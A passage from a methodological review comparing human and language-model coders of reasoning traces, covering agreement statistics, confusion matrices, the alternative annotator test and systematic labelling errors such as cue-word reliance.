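Lee and colleagues report much higher values. Four of the authors labelled 31 traces, with two working separately on each trace before discussing their differences. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.885 for the labels of 1,657 segments, chosen from eight codes, and 0.919 for the links between segments.

These traces have about 53 coded segments each, so a large number of segments doesn't by itself prevent high agreement. Segment size probably matters more. A segment in *ReasoningFlow* is at most a sentence, and one author had already split the sentences that seemed to have two functions. Huang and colleagues mostly used whole paragraphs, so their coders often had to decide which of several functions was the main one.

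The codes in *ReasoningFlow* also seem to need less interpretation. A coder can identify a restatement by finding the earlier text it repeats, but has to judge a paragraph's purpose to decide whether it diagnoses a fault or plans a repair.

The high agreement values apply to a narrow set of texts. All 31 traces came from one model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and dealt with mathematics, physics or chemistry. The 1,260 traces that language models later labelled came from five models, and 120 of them argue for or against statements such as "We should prohibit flag burning." The human agreement figures don't cover argumentative traces like these, in which facts may be harder to distinguish from inferences.

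Like any pooled coefficient, this alpha gives little information about agreement on the rare codes. In the larger dataset, 2.8% of segments are assumptions and 1.1% are examples. At those rates, the hand-labelled segments would include about 46 assumptions and 18 examples. The paper relies on the assumption code to count proofs by contradiction, so agreement on that code would be useful to know.

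The agreement figure for links needs more care because chance agreement is high. The items are 122,630 pairs of segments, and each pair has either no link or one of 14 kinds. In the larger dataset, a segment has 1.3 to 2.0 incoming links on average. At that rate, only about 2% to 3% of the pairs would have a link, and two people who drew that many links at random would agree on about 95% of the pairs.

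Alpha corrects for this chance agreement, but it combines two kinds of disagreement. If the coders disagreed only about whether a link exists, an alpha of 0.919 means that about 92% of one coder's links had an identical counterpart in the other's work. If they disagreed only about the kind of link, the figure is about 84%.

The coders did disagree about the kind of link, often because they had labelled a segment differently. For example, a coder who labels a segment Reasoning uses "infer" to link it to a step that follows from it, while one who labels it Planning uses "execute".

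Agreement on the links alone would therefore be more informative. Lee and colleagues calculate such a score for language models, leaving out the blank pairs, but give only alpha for their human coders. They could report one figure for whether two segments are linked and another for the kind of link.

### Labelling whole traces

In *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation*, Halim, Chen and colleagues (2025) assigned codes to whole traces. They collected 1,150 traces from five open models that had each attempted 230 Python tasks. Two people with more than five years of programming experience developed a list of reasoning actions from 725 of the traces. They then independently labelled the other 425, recording every action they found in each trace, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.705.

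This task is easier in one respect, because the coders only had to agree that an action occurs somewhere in a trace, not where or how often. They had also practised on 725 traces from the same models. Given these advantages, an agreement score of 0.705 is only respectable.

The value is also hard to interpret because Halim and colleagues don't explain how they calculated kappa for traces with several labels. If they pooled yes-or-no answers about all the codes, a high kappa could mean very little.

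If half of the codes occur in 95% of traces and the other half in 5%, two coders who assign codes at those rates without reading the traces will agree on 90.5% of the yes-or-no answers. Across all the codes, half of the answers are yes, so the chance agreement used to calculate kappa is only 50%, and kappa is 0.81.

The real coders did read the traces, and the team may have calculated kappa differently. But some codes, such as identifying the task, probably apply to nearly every trace, so a separate kappa for each code would be more convincing.

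The list also changed after the coders had finished their independent labelling. They could mark a trace as "pending" if no code fitted, and this led the team to add a code for checks of programming style. The independent labelling therefore did not test one of the final 15 codes.

### Studies without a human–human figure

The main texts of Li and colleagues' two studies, including the one that introduced ThinkARM, give no coefficient for agreement between people, which makes their comparisons with language models harder to judge. In the earlier study, GPT-4.1 matched 68.1% of the human sentence labels. This may mean that it is a mediocre coder, or that it did about as well as a second person would have. The two people who coded Huang and colleagues' main sample agreed on 68.6% of segments, but they used a different codebook and different units.

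Lee and colleagues compare five earlier schemes for describing the structure of traces. They write that none of the earlier schemes was validated by measuring agreement between annotators, but their comparison table lists two as verified by several people: *Thought Anchors* and PARC, which links each step to its premises. Both statements could be true if several people checked the labels but nobody calculated how well they agreed.

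The table lists no figure for agreement between human coders for *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, which divides a trace into four stages: defining the problem, reaching a first solution, reconsidering it and giving the final answer. Without a measurement, we can only guess that people would agree easily on stages this broad.

### Judging quality instead of function

Agreement can be far lower when people judge how good the reasoning is than when they apply codes like those above, which describe what a piece of text does. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Shin (2026) had people rate whether language models' explanations stayed faithful to the evidence supplied with a factual claim. Ten people each rated 30 items in Korean, on claims from a Wikipedia-based collection, and three each rated 200 items in English, on scientific claims. They scored each explanation from 1 to 5 and said whether it contained an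 unsupported claim.

Fleiss' kappa for the score was at most 0.018 in either group. The three English raters gave the same score to 4.5% of the items, compared with an expected 4% if they had chosen scores at random.

The scale partly explains the low agreement. Fleiss' kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement, just like a 1 and a 5. A coefficient that gave partial credit for close scores would be fairer. The English raters agreed more on the yes-or-no question about unsupported claims, with kappas between 0.15 and 0.58 for the three pairs. In the Korean group, agreement on that question was also close to zero. One rater reported an unsupported claim in every explanation, while another did so in only 5%.

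When the same two people rated the English items, the one who had flagged everything flagged 72%, and the one who had flagged 5% flagged 52.5%. Shin treats such shifts as evidence that individual raters are unstable. The two groups rated different explanations, so some change is natural, but if one set had contained more unsupported claims, both rates should have moved in the same direction. These raters do not seem to have had a fixed idea of what counts as unsupported.

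The raters apparently had no specialist training, although the English items came from biomedical research. Shin leaves open whether experts or a more detailed rubric would do better. The result therefore shows how badly people can do at rating quality, but it does not estimate how well they could do with proper preparation.

Other evidence suggests that quality is hard to rate even in simple texts. Lee and colleagues used an existing collection of arguments whose quality crowd workers had rated from 0 to 1. Two almost equivalent arguments, both saying that capital punishment goes against God's will, scored 0.42 and 1.0. The team averaged the scores of equivalent arguments to reduce this noise.

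They also checked 153 steps that a language model had marked as errors. They judged 94 to be real errors, 30 not to be errors, and 29 to be "somewhat" errors. Nearly a fifth of these steps therefore had no clear label, even in traces about mathematics and science.

The people, texts and scales all differed, so these results don't cleanly compare agreement on function with agreement on quality. A fairer test would have the same coders label both the function and the correctness of the same segments.

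The distinction still matters when writing a codebook, because some codes that seem to describe only function also require a judgement of quality. To apply "corrects an error", a coder has to decide that the earlier step was wrong. Coders will probably agree more often on "changes an earlier result", because they only have to compare two passages.

### Comparing the designs

The table also includes the pilot by Ramineni and colleagues.

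| Study | Unit | Codes | Coders | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, check | Paragraph or part of one | 6, one per segment | Three authors | 92 segments, 8 traces | Fleiss' kappa 0.790 |
| Huang and colleagues, main sample | Paragraph or part of one | 6, one per segment | Two authors | 3,943 segments, 104 traces | Cohen's kappa 0.57 |
| Lee and colleagues, segments | Sentence or part of one | 8, one per segment | Four authors, two per trace | 1,657 segments, 31 traces | Alpha 0.885 |
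| Lee and colleagues, links | Pair of segments | 14 kinds of link, or none | Four authors, two per trace | 122,630 pairs, 31 traces | Alpha 0.919 |
| Halim and colleagues | Whole trace | 14 (later 15), several per trace | The two people who developed the codes | 425 traces | Cohen's kappa 0.705 |
| Ramineni and colleagues, pilot | Whole trace | 8 yes-or-no questions | Two people who refined the instructions | 12 traces, labelled twice | Kappa 1.00 for six of seven codes, after discussion |
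| Shin | Whole explanation | Score from 1 to 5 | Ten raters and three raters | 30 items and 200 items | Fleiss' kappa at most 0.018 |

Agreement on codes for function tends to be higher with short units, boundaries that someone else has already drawn, and codes that a coder can apply by looking at nearby text. It also tends to be higher with small samples and traces from a single model, which are reasons for caution. The studies differ in too many ways to show how much each feature contributes. A team could learn more by having the same two people label the same traces by paragraph and by sentence.

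In all the studies of function, the coders had helped to develop the codes or refine the instructions, which probably raised their agreement. People who have spent weeks discussing difficult sentences share conventions that never reach the written codebook, so high agreement between them does not show that a newcomer could learn the same distinctions from the codebook alone. With paragraph-sized segments and many traces, even coders who had written their own codebook reached an agreement of only 0.57, and newcomers would probably do worse.

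## How closely language-model coders match humans

A language model that labels reasoning traces is like a new member of the coding team, because the prompt is its only source for the team's conventions. Researchers therefore compare its labels with human labels on a sample before using it on the remaining traces.

### How a model labels a trace

The procedure that Li and colleagues used for ThinkARM is a good example:

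1. The team chose 9 of its 100 mathematics problems, covering a range of topics, and labelled by hand every sentence that the 15 models had written in response to them. These were the reference labels.
2. The team divided each response into numbered sentences and sent them to the coding model in batches.
3. Each prompt contained the guidebook, the mathematics problem, the full response, and the preceding sentences with the labels that the model had already given them.
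4. For each new sentence, the model wrote a short reason and then one of the eight codes.
5. The team ran four candidate models on the reference sentences and chose GPT-5, which matched the human labels most often.
6. GPT-5 labelled all 410,991 sentences.

The surrounding text helps the model recognise checks such as "x has to be even" in the invented passage. Supplying the earlier labels should also keep the coding consistent within a trace. But a mistake can spread. If the model labels the start of a long check as Implement, it may give the following sentences the same label.

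Li and colleagues asked the model to give reasons for its labels, aiming to make the labels more reliable. Writing the reason first may well help a model apply the guidebook, and it gives people something to inspect. But they report no comparison with labels produced without reasons, and a model can give a sensible reason for a wrong label.

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee and colleagues had a model label all the segments of a trace at once. For links between segments, they asked about one segment at a time and listed only the link types the codebook allows for it. They identified conclusions in a separate pass because the models sometimes labelled a whole trace without marking any.

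### What a kappa of 0.83 contains

In ThinkARM, the candidate models' kappas with the human labels were 0.829 for GPT-5, 0.827 for GPT-4.1, 0.787 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.760 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first two are above Krippendorff's threshold of 0.800.

The evidence for choosing GPT-5 over GPT-4.1 is thin. The paper puts the reference set at 7,067 sentences, but its confusion matrices add up to 7,799, and only the larger number reproduces the published accuracy figures. Of the 7,799 sentences, GPT-5 matched the human label on 6,733 and GPT-4.1 on 6,715. The matrices imply that exactly one of the two models was right on at least 790 sentences. If the models were equally good, a gap of 18 or more would appear by chance about half the time.

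The two models still label quite differently. The confusion matrices yield a separate kappa for each code, treated as a yes-or-no question:

| Code | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Analyze | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Plan | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Implement | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Explore | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Verify | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Monitor | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
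| Answer | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

A team could reasonably choose its coder by the codes that its main finding depends on. GPT-5 is the better coder for a study of exploration or verification, and GPT-4.1 for a study of monitoring. Neither is better on both codes in ThinkARM's strongest positive predictor of a correct answer, the move from Explore to Monitor. Gemini 2.5 Pro has an overall kappa of 0.76, but its agreement with human coders is much lower on Verify and Monitor.

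The same model's agreement with human labels can also vary widely between studies. GPT-4.1 matched at most 68.1% of the human sentence labels when it had the guidebook in an earlier study by an overlapping team, but matched 86.1% in ThinkARM. Between the studies, the team changed the guidebook, the codes, the problems and the models whose traces it labelled. Any of these changes could have raised agreement, as could differences in the prompts or in how people made the reference labels.

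The kappa of 0.83 therefore applies only to GPT-5 with this guidebook and these texts. Another team that uses GPT-5 with its own codebook has to measure agreement again. Newer models have since replaced all four candidates and may do better, but newer or larger models aren't always better coders. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Li and colleagues' reference labels all come from olympiad problems, but they also used GPT-5 to label other texts. The text it labelled as Verify made up 56% of the tokens in Qwen3-32B's traces on 50 grade-school word problems, compared with 11% on the olympiad problems. Qwen3-32B may really check easy answers that much, but it would have been worth labelling a few of the grade-school traces by hand to check GPT-5's labels.

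### Lower agreement on links

*ReasoningFlow* provides a useful comparison because Lee and colleagues measured agreement between people on the same 31 traces. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for segment labels and for links between segments.

| Coders compared | Segment labels | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.885 | 0.919 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and people | 0.812 | 0.677 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and people | 0.820 | 0.607 |
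| GPT-5.1 and people | 0.761 | 0.604 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and people | 0.749 | 0.576 |
| GPT-5-mini and people | 0.741 | 0.444 |

The paper also reports F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the human labels that the model found. Gemini 3 Flash had the best F1 for segment labels (0.865), and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best for links (0.646).

The distance of alpha from 1 measures how much coders disagree. On segment labels, the best model disagreed with people about 1.6 times as much as people disagreed with one another, and on links about four times as much. A model labels a segment by choosing among a handful of codes, but to label the segment's links it has to find the few earlier segments that the segment depends on, possibly among hundreds, and then choose the kind of each link.

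The links in the full dataset may be somewhat less accurate than the best score would indicate. Requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro failed three times in a row for 289 of the 1,260 traces, so the team labelled those traces entirely with Gemini 3 Flash, whose F1 for links was only 0.583. The second pass used about 2.6 million input tokens per trace, compared with less than half a million in the first, so the weaker coder probably labelled many of the longest traces.

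### Lower still on agent steps

Models also label records of agents, which are models that work in steps and can use tools. These records are broader than reasoning traces because each step may contain reasoning, a message and a command. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) used the open model GPT-OSS-120B to label them. For each step, the model quoted up to three short passages and assigned each to one of ten groups of behaviour, then to a finer code. It could also read the eight preceding steps.

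The software accepted only codes from the list and quotations that appeared word for word in the step. This prevents invented codes and invented text, but a real quotation can still receive the wrong label. To check the labels, one person coded 56 steps from eight runs. The published kappas and totals also reveal how often the person and the model marked the same step:

| Group | Person | Model | Both | Kappa |
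|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 16 | 23 | 8 | 0.11 |
| Retrieval | 11 | 5 | 4 | 0.43 |
| Reasoning | 8 | 18 | 4 | 0.14 |
| Planning | 11 | 22 | 7 | 0.22 |
| Evaluate | 7 | 9 | 0 | −0.16 |
| Deciding | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Executing | 41 | 34 | 28 | 0.25 |
| Reflection | 6 | 2 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Memory | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

Neither coder used the tenth group, Learning. The kappa for all the decisions together was 0.30, and only Retrieval had a higher kappa on its own. The pooled kappa is higher than most of the others because it also reflects the coders' shared recognition that Executing is more common than the other groups.

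With only 56 steps, the individual values are very uncertain. Rough 95% intervals run from −0.17 to 0.39 for Grounding and from 0.06 to 0.80 for Retrieval, so the difference between those two groups could be chance. The generally poor match is harder to attribute to chance. The person and the model never marked the same step as Evaluate, and the model did not give the Memory label to any of the 13 steps that the person marked as Memory.

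GPT-OSS-120B may be a poor coder, but these groups may also be hard for anyone to tell apart. A second person's labels for the same 56 steps would have helped distinguish these explanations. Zhao and colleagues then used the model's labels for 947,383 steps.

### Checking the decision that a finding depends on

In some studies, a model makes several decisions in a row. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 first decide whether each step in a mathematical trace was reflective. A step counted only if it explicitly monitored, evaluated or revised the model's own reasoning. GPT-5 then sorted the reflective steps into those that rethought the strategy and those that rechecked an earlier result. Finally, it decided whether each recheck had corrected an error or only confirmed the result.

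A mistake at the first stage affects the later ones. If GPT-5 fails to mark a check as reflective, it never labels whether that check corrected anything. Human coders therefore need to test the first decision on ordinary steps, including those the model did not mark.

The last decision needs a separate test. Long and colleagues report that 85% to 95% of rechecks only confirmed an earlier result. About a third of all steps were reflective, and in the traces of one model, Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of those were rechecks. Corrective rechecks would then make up about 1% to 3% of all steps, or roughly 7 to 29 in a random sample of 1,000. Overall kappa on that sample could therefore be high even if coders agreed poorly about corrections. Drawing a second sample from the rechecks alone would solve this.

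A study also has to measure agreement on the quantity it reports. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash list the steps that backtrack in each trace, and ranked 12 models partly by the number of steps listed. If a person found three such steps in a trace where Gemini listed nine, the two would agree that the trace contains backtracking, but their counts would differ by a factor of three.

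Overcounting by a factor of three for every model would leave the order of the 12 models unchanged, but overcounting only for wordy models would distort it. A yes-or-no comparison for each trace can't distinguish these cases, so the human check should compare counts, separately for each ranked model.

### When people edit a model's labels

Correcting a model's labels is much quicker than labelling a trace from scratch. Lee and colleagues had one person edit the automatic labels of 30 traces. The F1 score between the labels before and after editing was 0.909 for segments and 0.869 for links.

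The score for links is far above the 0.646 that the best model reached against independent human labels, while the score for segment labels rose less, from 0.865. Part of the difference may come from the traces, since the 30 edited ones were randomly selected from a more varied set than the 31 hand-labelled ones. But Lee and colleagues expect that a person labelling from scratch would have agreed less with the model.

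Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggestion one has already seen, can inflate agreement when a person edits a model's labels. An editor who would have labelled a sentence Planning may accept Reasoning if the model proposed it and it seems defensible. Suppose a model labels 20% of segments wrongly and the editor corrects half of those errors. The labels before and after editing will agree on 90% of segments, although the model was right on only 80%, and 10% of the final labels will still be wrong.

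Anchoring is probably stronger for links than for segment labels, because an editor can see a wrong label but can find a missing link only by searching the earlier text for a connection that the model did not propose. In a separate check, the team looked at 30 pairs of segments that had no link but scored very high on a measure based on the model's attention, and found that seven should have been linked. The team chose these pairs for their high scores, so the result doesn't show how common missing links are overall.

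The same limitation applies to the "workflow concordance" of .91 in the study of young people's mental health. Such figures still help in estimating what a project will cost.

Some papers use terms that leave the kind of comparison unclear. Li and colleagues describe the ThinkARM reference set as both manually annotated and "human-verified". If people labelled the text from scratch, the kappa of 0.83 is a fair measure of GPT-5's agreement with human coders. If they checked labels that a model had proposed, the figure would be harder to interpret. The description of the procedure suggests that people labelled the text from scratch, but the paper doesn't say so explicitly.

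Editing can still produce good labels, and a team can measure how far its editors defer to the model by having a second person label some of the same traces from scratch, or by planting errors. If a team changes 50 correct labels to wrong ones before the review and the editor restores 30, the editor has missed 40% of the planted errors. The editor will probably miss at least that share of the model's own errors, which tend to be more plausible than planted ones.

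### When models agree with one another

Treating agreement between two models as evidence of accuracy is risky, as the ThinkARM results show, even though a second model costs far less than a second person. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 have almost the same kappa with the human labels, yet the confusion matrices imply that they labelled at least 938 of the 7,799 sentences differently, so they agreed on at most 88%.

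If the two models agreed on 88% of the sentences, they would have given the same label to 6,861 of them, and on 532 of those the shared label would have differed from the human one. A comparison between the models would count all 532 as successes, so even 88% agreement would not mean that 88% of the labels were right.

Models may share errors because they learned from similar text or received the same ambiguous instruction, so adding a third model may not help much. Disagreement between models is more informative, since at least one of them must differ from the reference label. A team with little time for human coding could start with the sentences its models disagree on. It would also need to check a random sample of the sentences they agree on to find shared errors.

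A single model's consistency is also weak evidence of accuracy. To find which features of behaviour were stable enough to describe a model, Zhao and colleagues randomly split the runs for each model and kind of task into two halves and compared the averages. The share of behaviour labelled Reasoning had a reliability of 0.96 on this test, but the kappa between GPT-OSS-120B and the human coder for that group was only 0.14.

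These results are compatible. A coder that is unreliable on single steps can still produce a stable average over many steps, because random errors largely cancel out. But a coder that consistently mistakes another behaviour for reasoning will also produce a stable average, so the reliability of 0.96 doesn't show that the feature measures reasoning.

### Agreement between people as the yardstick

Agreement between a model and a person is hard to judge without knowing how often people agree with each other. If two people each label 85% of segments correctly, make their mistakes independently and never choose the same wrong label, they will agree on about 72% of segments. A model that agrees with one of them on 72% is about as good as the other person, and even a model that makes no mistakes will agree with each of them on only 85%. If the two people had agreed on 95% of segments, a model that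 agreed with one of them on 72% would clearly be worse than either.

A model can agree with one human coder more closely than another human coder does. This happens when the model's labels are closer to the coders' shared judgments than each coder's own labels are. It can also happen when the model has learned one coder's habits from the examples in its prompt.

ThinkARM doesn't report agreement between human coders, so it isn't clear how many of GPT-5's 1,066 mismatches are the model's mistakes. Some may come from an inconsistency in the guidebook. Its section on Plan assigns sentences beginning "Let's denote" to Analyze, but its section on Implement lists "Let's denote x=10" as typical wording for that code. Two careful people could label such a sentence differently, and a model would be marked wrong if it chose the label that wasn't in the reference set.

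*ReasoningFlow* reports agreement among human coders and between the model and humans, which makes its results for links easier to interpret. The human coders reached an alpha of 0.919, so a vague codebook can't be the main reason the model reached only 0.677. It would be fairer to compare the model with an outsider given the same written instructions, who might also have scored below 0.919.

In 2025, Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed a formal way to make this comparison, the alternative annotator test. It asks whether a model could take the place of one human coder:

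1. At least three people and the model label the same items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher counts how many of the remaining people that person agrees with, and how many the model agrees with.
3. The researcher calculates the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
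4. A statistical test asks whether the model's share is greater than the person's share minus an allowance, called ε (epsilon). The allowance reflects how much cheaper the model is.
5. The researcher repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose three coders and a model label 100 segments. When the researcher sets coder C aside, the model and C tie on 80 segments, the model does better on 8, and C does better on 12. The model therefore does at least as well as C on 88% of the segments (0.88), and C does at least as well as the model on 92% (0.92). Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the human coders are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The model succeeds against C with an allowance of 0.2 but fails with 0.1, because the result is not statistically significant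 at the smaller allowance.

Researchers therefore need to justify the allowance before anyone sees the results. A higher value for experts makes sense because their time is expensive. But it also lets a model that replaces an expert fall further behind than one that replaces a crowd worker, which may be unsuitable for a study of subtle differences between codes.

The standard form of the test, like the usual confidence intervals, treats segments from one trace as independent, so resampling whole traces would be safer. The test also counts all codes together, so the model in the example could pass even if the 12 segments on which C did better included every case of backtracking. Researchers interested in a rare code should run the test on a sample with enough cases of it.

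The test is easier to pass when the human coders agree less with each other. In Shin's study, people's scores for the faithfulness of explanations agreed little more than expected by chance. A model that chose scores at random, in similar proportions, would do about as well as any of those raters and could pass with enough items. Reports of the test should therefore also give the agreement between human coders.

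The test would require little new work. Three people labelled 92 segments in the check by Huang and colleagues, which would be enough for a first attempt, since Calderon and colleagues consider a few dozen items sufficient. *ReasoningFlow* would need a third coder for its 31 traces, and ThinkARM would need at least two more sets of human labels.

Passing the test supports replacing one coder among several, but researchers usually want a model to replace all of them. When several people misread the codebook in different ways, their mistakes partly cancel out. A model that labels 410,991 sentences on its own may repeat the same misreading throughout.

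## Systematic errors of language-model coders

GPT-4.1 overstated how much checking there is in the traces that Li and colleagues coded by hand. It labelled 28.4% of the sentences in the test set Verify, while people gave that label to 20.3%. GPT-4.1 matched 80.5% of the human labels overall, with a kappa of 0.764, which many papers would present as good agreement, but these figures don't show that it overused Verify.

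Most of the mistakes were in the same direction, so they did not cancel out as random mistakes largely would have. Labelling more traces would have made the figure more precise without correcting it.

### Where the extra verification came from

The confusion matrix shows where GPT-4.1's labels differed from the human labels. Each row is a human label, each column is a GPT-4.1 label, and the cells are percentages of all sentences. The totals add up to 99.8% rather than 100% because they are sums of rounded cells.

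| Human label | Verify | Read | Analyze | Plan | Implement | Explore | Monitor | Human total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | 18.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 20.3 |
| Read | 0.5 | 11.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| Analyze | **4.8** | 0.8 | 16.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 25.6 |
| Plan | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 7.2 |
| Implement | **3.2** | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 17.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 21.8 |
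| Explore | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 0.1 | 6.7 |
| Monitor | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1 total | 28.4 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 17.7 | 9.6 | 7.5 | 99.8 |

The two cells in bold account for most of the excess. GPT-4.1 chose Verify where people had chosen Analyze in 4.8% of all test sentences, and where they had chosen Implement in 3.2%. The opposite mistakes occurred in only 0.4% and 0.3%. In a test set of about 926 sentences, that means GPT-4.1 labelled Analyze sentences as Verify about 44 times and Verify sentences as Analyze about 4 times, a difference far too large to be chance.

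Coding errors don't affect a label's total when they cancel out. For the Read label, GPT-4.1 missed 0.9% of sentences that people had called Read and wrongly added another 0.9%, so its total exactly matched the human total.

GPT-4.1 would be a good tool for collecting examples of checking, but not for measuring how much checking occurs. It found 91% of the sentences that people had labelled Verify, but only 65% of its Verify labels matched the human ones, so it would overstate the amount of checking by 40%. It also overstated Explore by 43%, mostly by taking sentences from Analyze, which lost nearly a third of them.

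Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on the human labels outside the test set. BERT was less accurate than GPT-4.1, matching only 73.2% of the test labels, but it came closer to the human share of Verify sentences. In its confusion matrix, BERT labelled 19.4% of sentences Verify, compared with 18.4% for the human coders. (That human share differs slightly from the one in GPT-4.1's matrix, so the two may not cover exactly the same sentences.) BERT made almost as many mistakes with Verify as GPT-4.1 did, but it wrongly added the label about as often as it missed it. It did not do better on every category, since it labelled 30.0% of sentences Analyze, compared with 26.5% for the human coders.

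GPT-4.1's confusion matrix covers only the test set. With the same prompt, the model matched just 68.1% of the sentence labels in the whole collection, and the paper doesn't show whether the model also overused Verify outside the test set.

One-sided errors also appear in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which examines how models evaluate sources. A language-model judge and a person labelled the same 100 reasoning traces. The judge labelled 79 of them as deferring to the source, and the person labelled 54. The judge alone applied the label to 27 traces and the person alone to 2, because the judge applied a looser standard for deference. A clearer boundary rule might fix that, but the paper's overall rate of deference would still need the kind of correction described in the next section.

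### Cue words

Segments that check something often contain "wait" or "let me check", so a model can label segments by these words instead of by what the segment does. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts each "wait" by whether it comes before or after the point where the probability of the answer jumps. Before the jump, "wait" typically introduces a new consideration or extends the current idea, while after it the word tends to introduce a double-check or a restatement. A coder that treats every "wait" as a check will therefore mislabel many of the earlier ones.

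Some prompts encourage language models to label segments by keyword. Roytburg and colleagues define backtracking as abandoning or correcting an earlier idea and adopting a new one, but they also prompt the judge to look for "But", "Wait", "However", "Hmm" and "Another". Suppose a trace contains "Wait, is that 51? Yes, it is." The idea doesn't change, so this isn't backtracking by their definition, but the judge could label it as backtracking because it contains "Wait".

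*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a stricter rule. Its judge must find an explicit cue and explain how the text after it revises the reasoning, for example by correcting a claim or changing the method. This should remove many false positives, but the software rejects any shift that has no explicit cue. A model that writes "17 is odd. Factoring gives x = 16" has changed its answer, but the change would not count. The rule therefore undercounts shifts in models that revise their work without such a cue.

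A model that relies on the same words as a keyword list will agree with the list even where both are wrong, so their agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct. In *From Emergence to Control* (2025), a list of about 17 expressions was used to detect reflections in DeepSeek-R1's output, and "wait" alone accounted for about 97.2% of those detected. *ReflCtrl* (2025) labels reflection by keywords and uses a language-model judge to validate the labels. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares the labels of GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a keyword method. Its models are especially likely to rely on the same words as the keyword method, because the prompt contains a single step and so gives them little to judge by except the wording.

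The more direct evidence that models rely too much on individual words comes from other kinds of text. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), models had to distinguish a character's goal from an attempt to reach it. Despite clear instructions, they often followed the verb, such as the one for "reach", and ignored the grammar around it. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues) describes a similar error from earlier classroom research, in which models treated any question beginning with "Why" as a request for reasoning.

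On reasoning traces, most of the evidence shows models missing a behaviour when its wording is mild. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, the human coder found 24 traces in which the model questioned a source. The language-model judge missed 11 of these, which were cases of subtle caveats and soft scepticism. It also added 8 traces that the human had not counted, so the totals (24 and 21) are close even though both coders found the behaviour in only 13 of the same traces.

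A code's name can also influence how a model applies it. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) tested this on political texts by replacing the names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", and by swapping names so that each was paired with the wrong definition. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, did worse in both cases, so they were relying partly on the names. Current models may follow definitions better. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) describes a fuller audit that also separates the influence of labelled examples. Researchers could easily run the neutral-name test on traces by renaming Verify to "Code 6" and keeping its definition. If the share of segments GPT-4.1 assigned to this code then fell from 28% towards 20%, the everyday meaning of "verify" would be a likely cause of the excess.

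Ahtisham and colleagues tested a way to detect wrong labels. Four models labelled teachers' utterances and explained each label, producing 30,300 explanations. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict from an explanation's words whether the label matched the human experts' label. It was correct for about 81% of held-out labels, with an F1 score of 0.83. Explanations of wrong labels contained more hedges such as "might" and were usually longer.

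The method helped less with the codes that most needed it. Even with a separate classifier for each code, F1 was only 0.48 for requests for reasoning and 0.46 for getting students to relate to one another's ideas. Like "verify", these codes depend on purpose rather than wording. The paper also describes its recall of 0.854 both as the share of wrong labels caught and as the share of right labels kept. These interpretations are incompatible, so it is unclear how many errors would go undetected.

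### The surrounding episode

A model may also label a sentence according to the sentences around it. Suppose a paragraph of a trace introduces a check and then spends ten sentences redoing the algebra. Under Li and colleagues' guidebook, the paragraph is Verify, but many of its sentences are Implement or Analyze. A model that gives every sentence the paragraph's label would produce the two large errors in GPT-4.1's matrix.

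That explanation is plausible, but the matrix alone can't distinguish it from reliance on cue words. The same corpus has human labels for paragraphs, so it is possible to check where GPT-4.1's false Verify labels fall. The surrounding text is probably responsible if most of them are inside Verify paragraphs, and cue words are if they are scattered through General paragraphs and begin with "Wait".

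*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) tries to prevent this error through its prompt, which gives the model the previous step as context but tells it to label only the action in the current step and ignore the previous step's tone. The instruction is sensible, but the model may not follow it. The same prompt also lists "Thus", "Perhaps" and "What if" as signs of particular codes, so the model may use these words as a shortcut instead of the previous step's tone.

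Removing the context would be worse, because a coder who sees only "Wait, x has to be even" can't tell that it is a check. A better test would put the same calculation after "Let me check" and after "To find the total", then compare how much human coders and the model change their labels. Some change may be correct, depending on the codebook, so the human labels are needed to judge whether the model's labels change too much.

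### Prompts, layout and answer format

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's choice depends on the prompt. The study used the same two business descriptions throughout and asked the model to choose A or B. It collected 20 answers for each version of the prompt and compared the probability of choosing A across versions.

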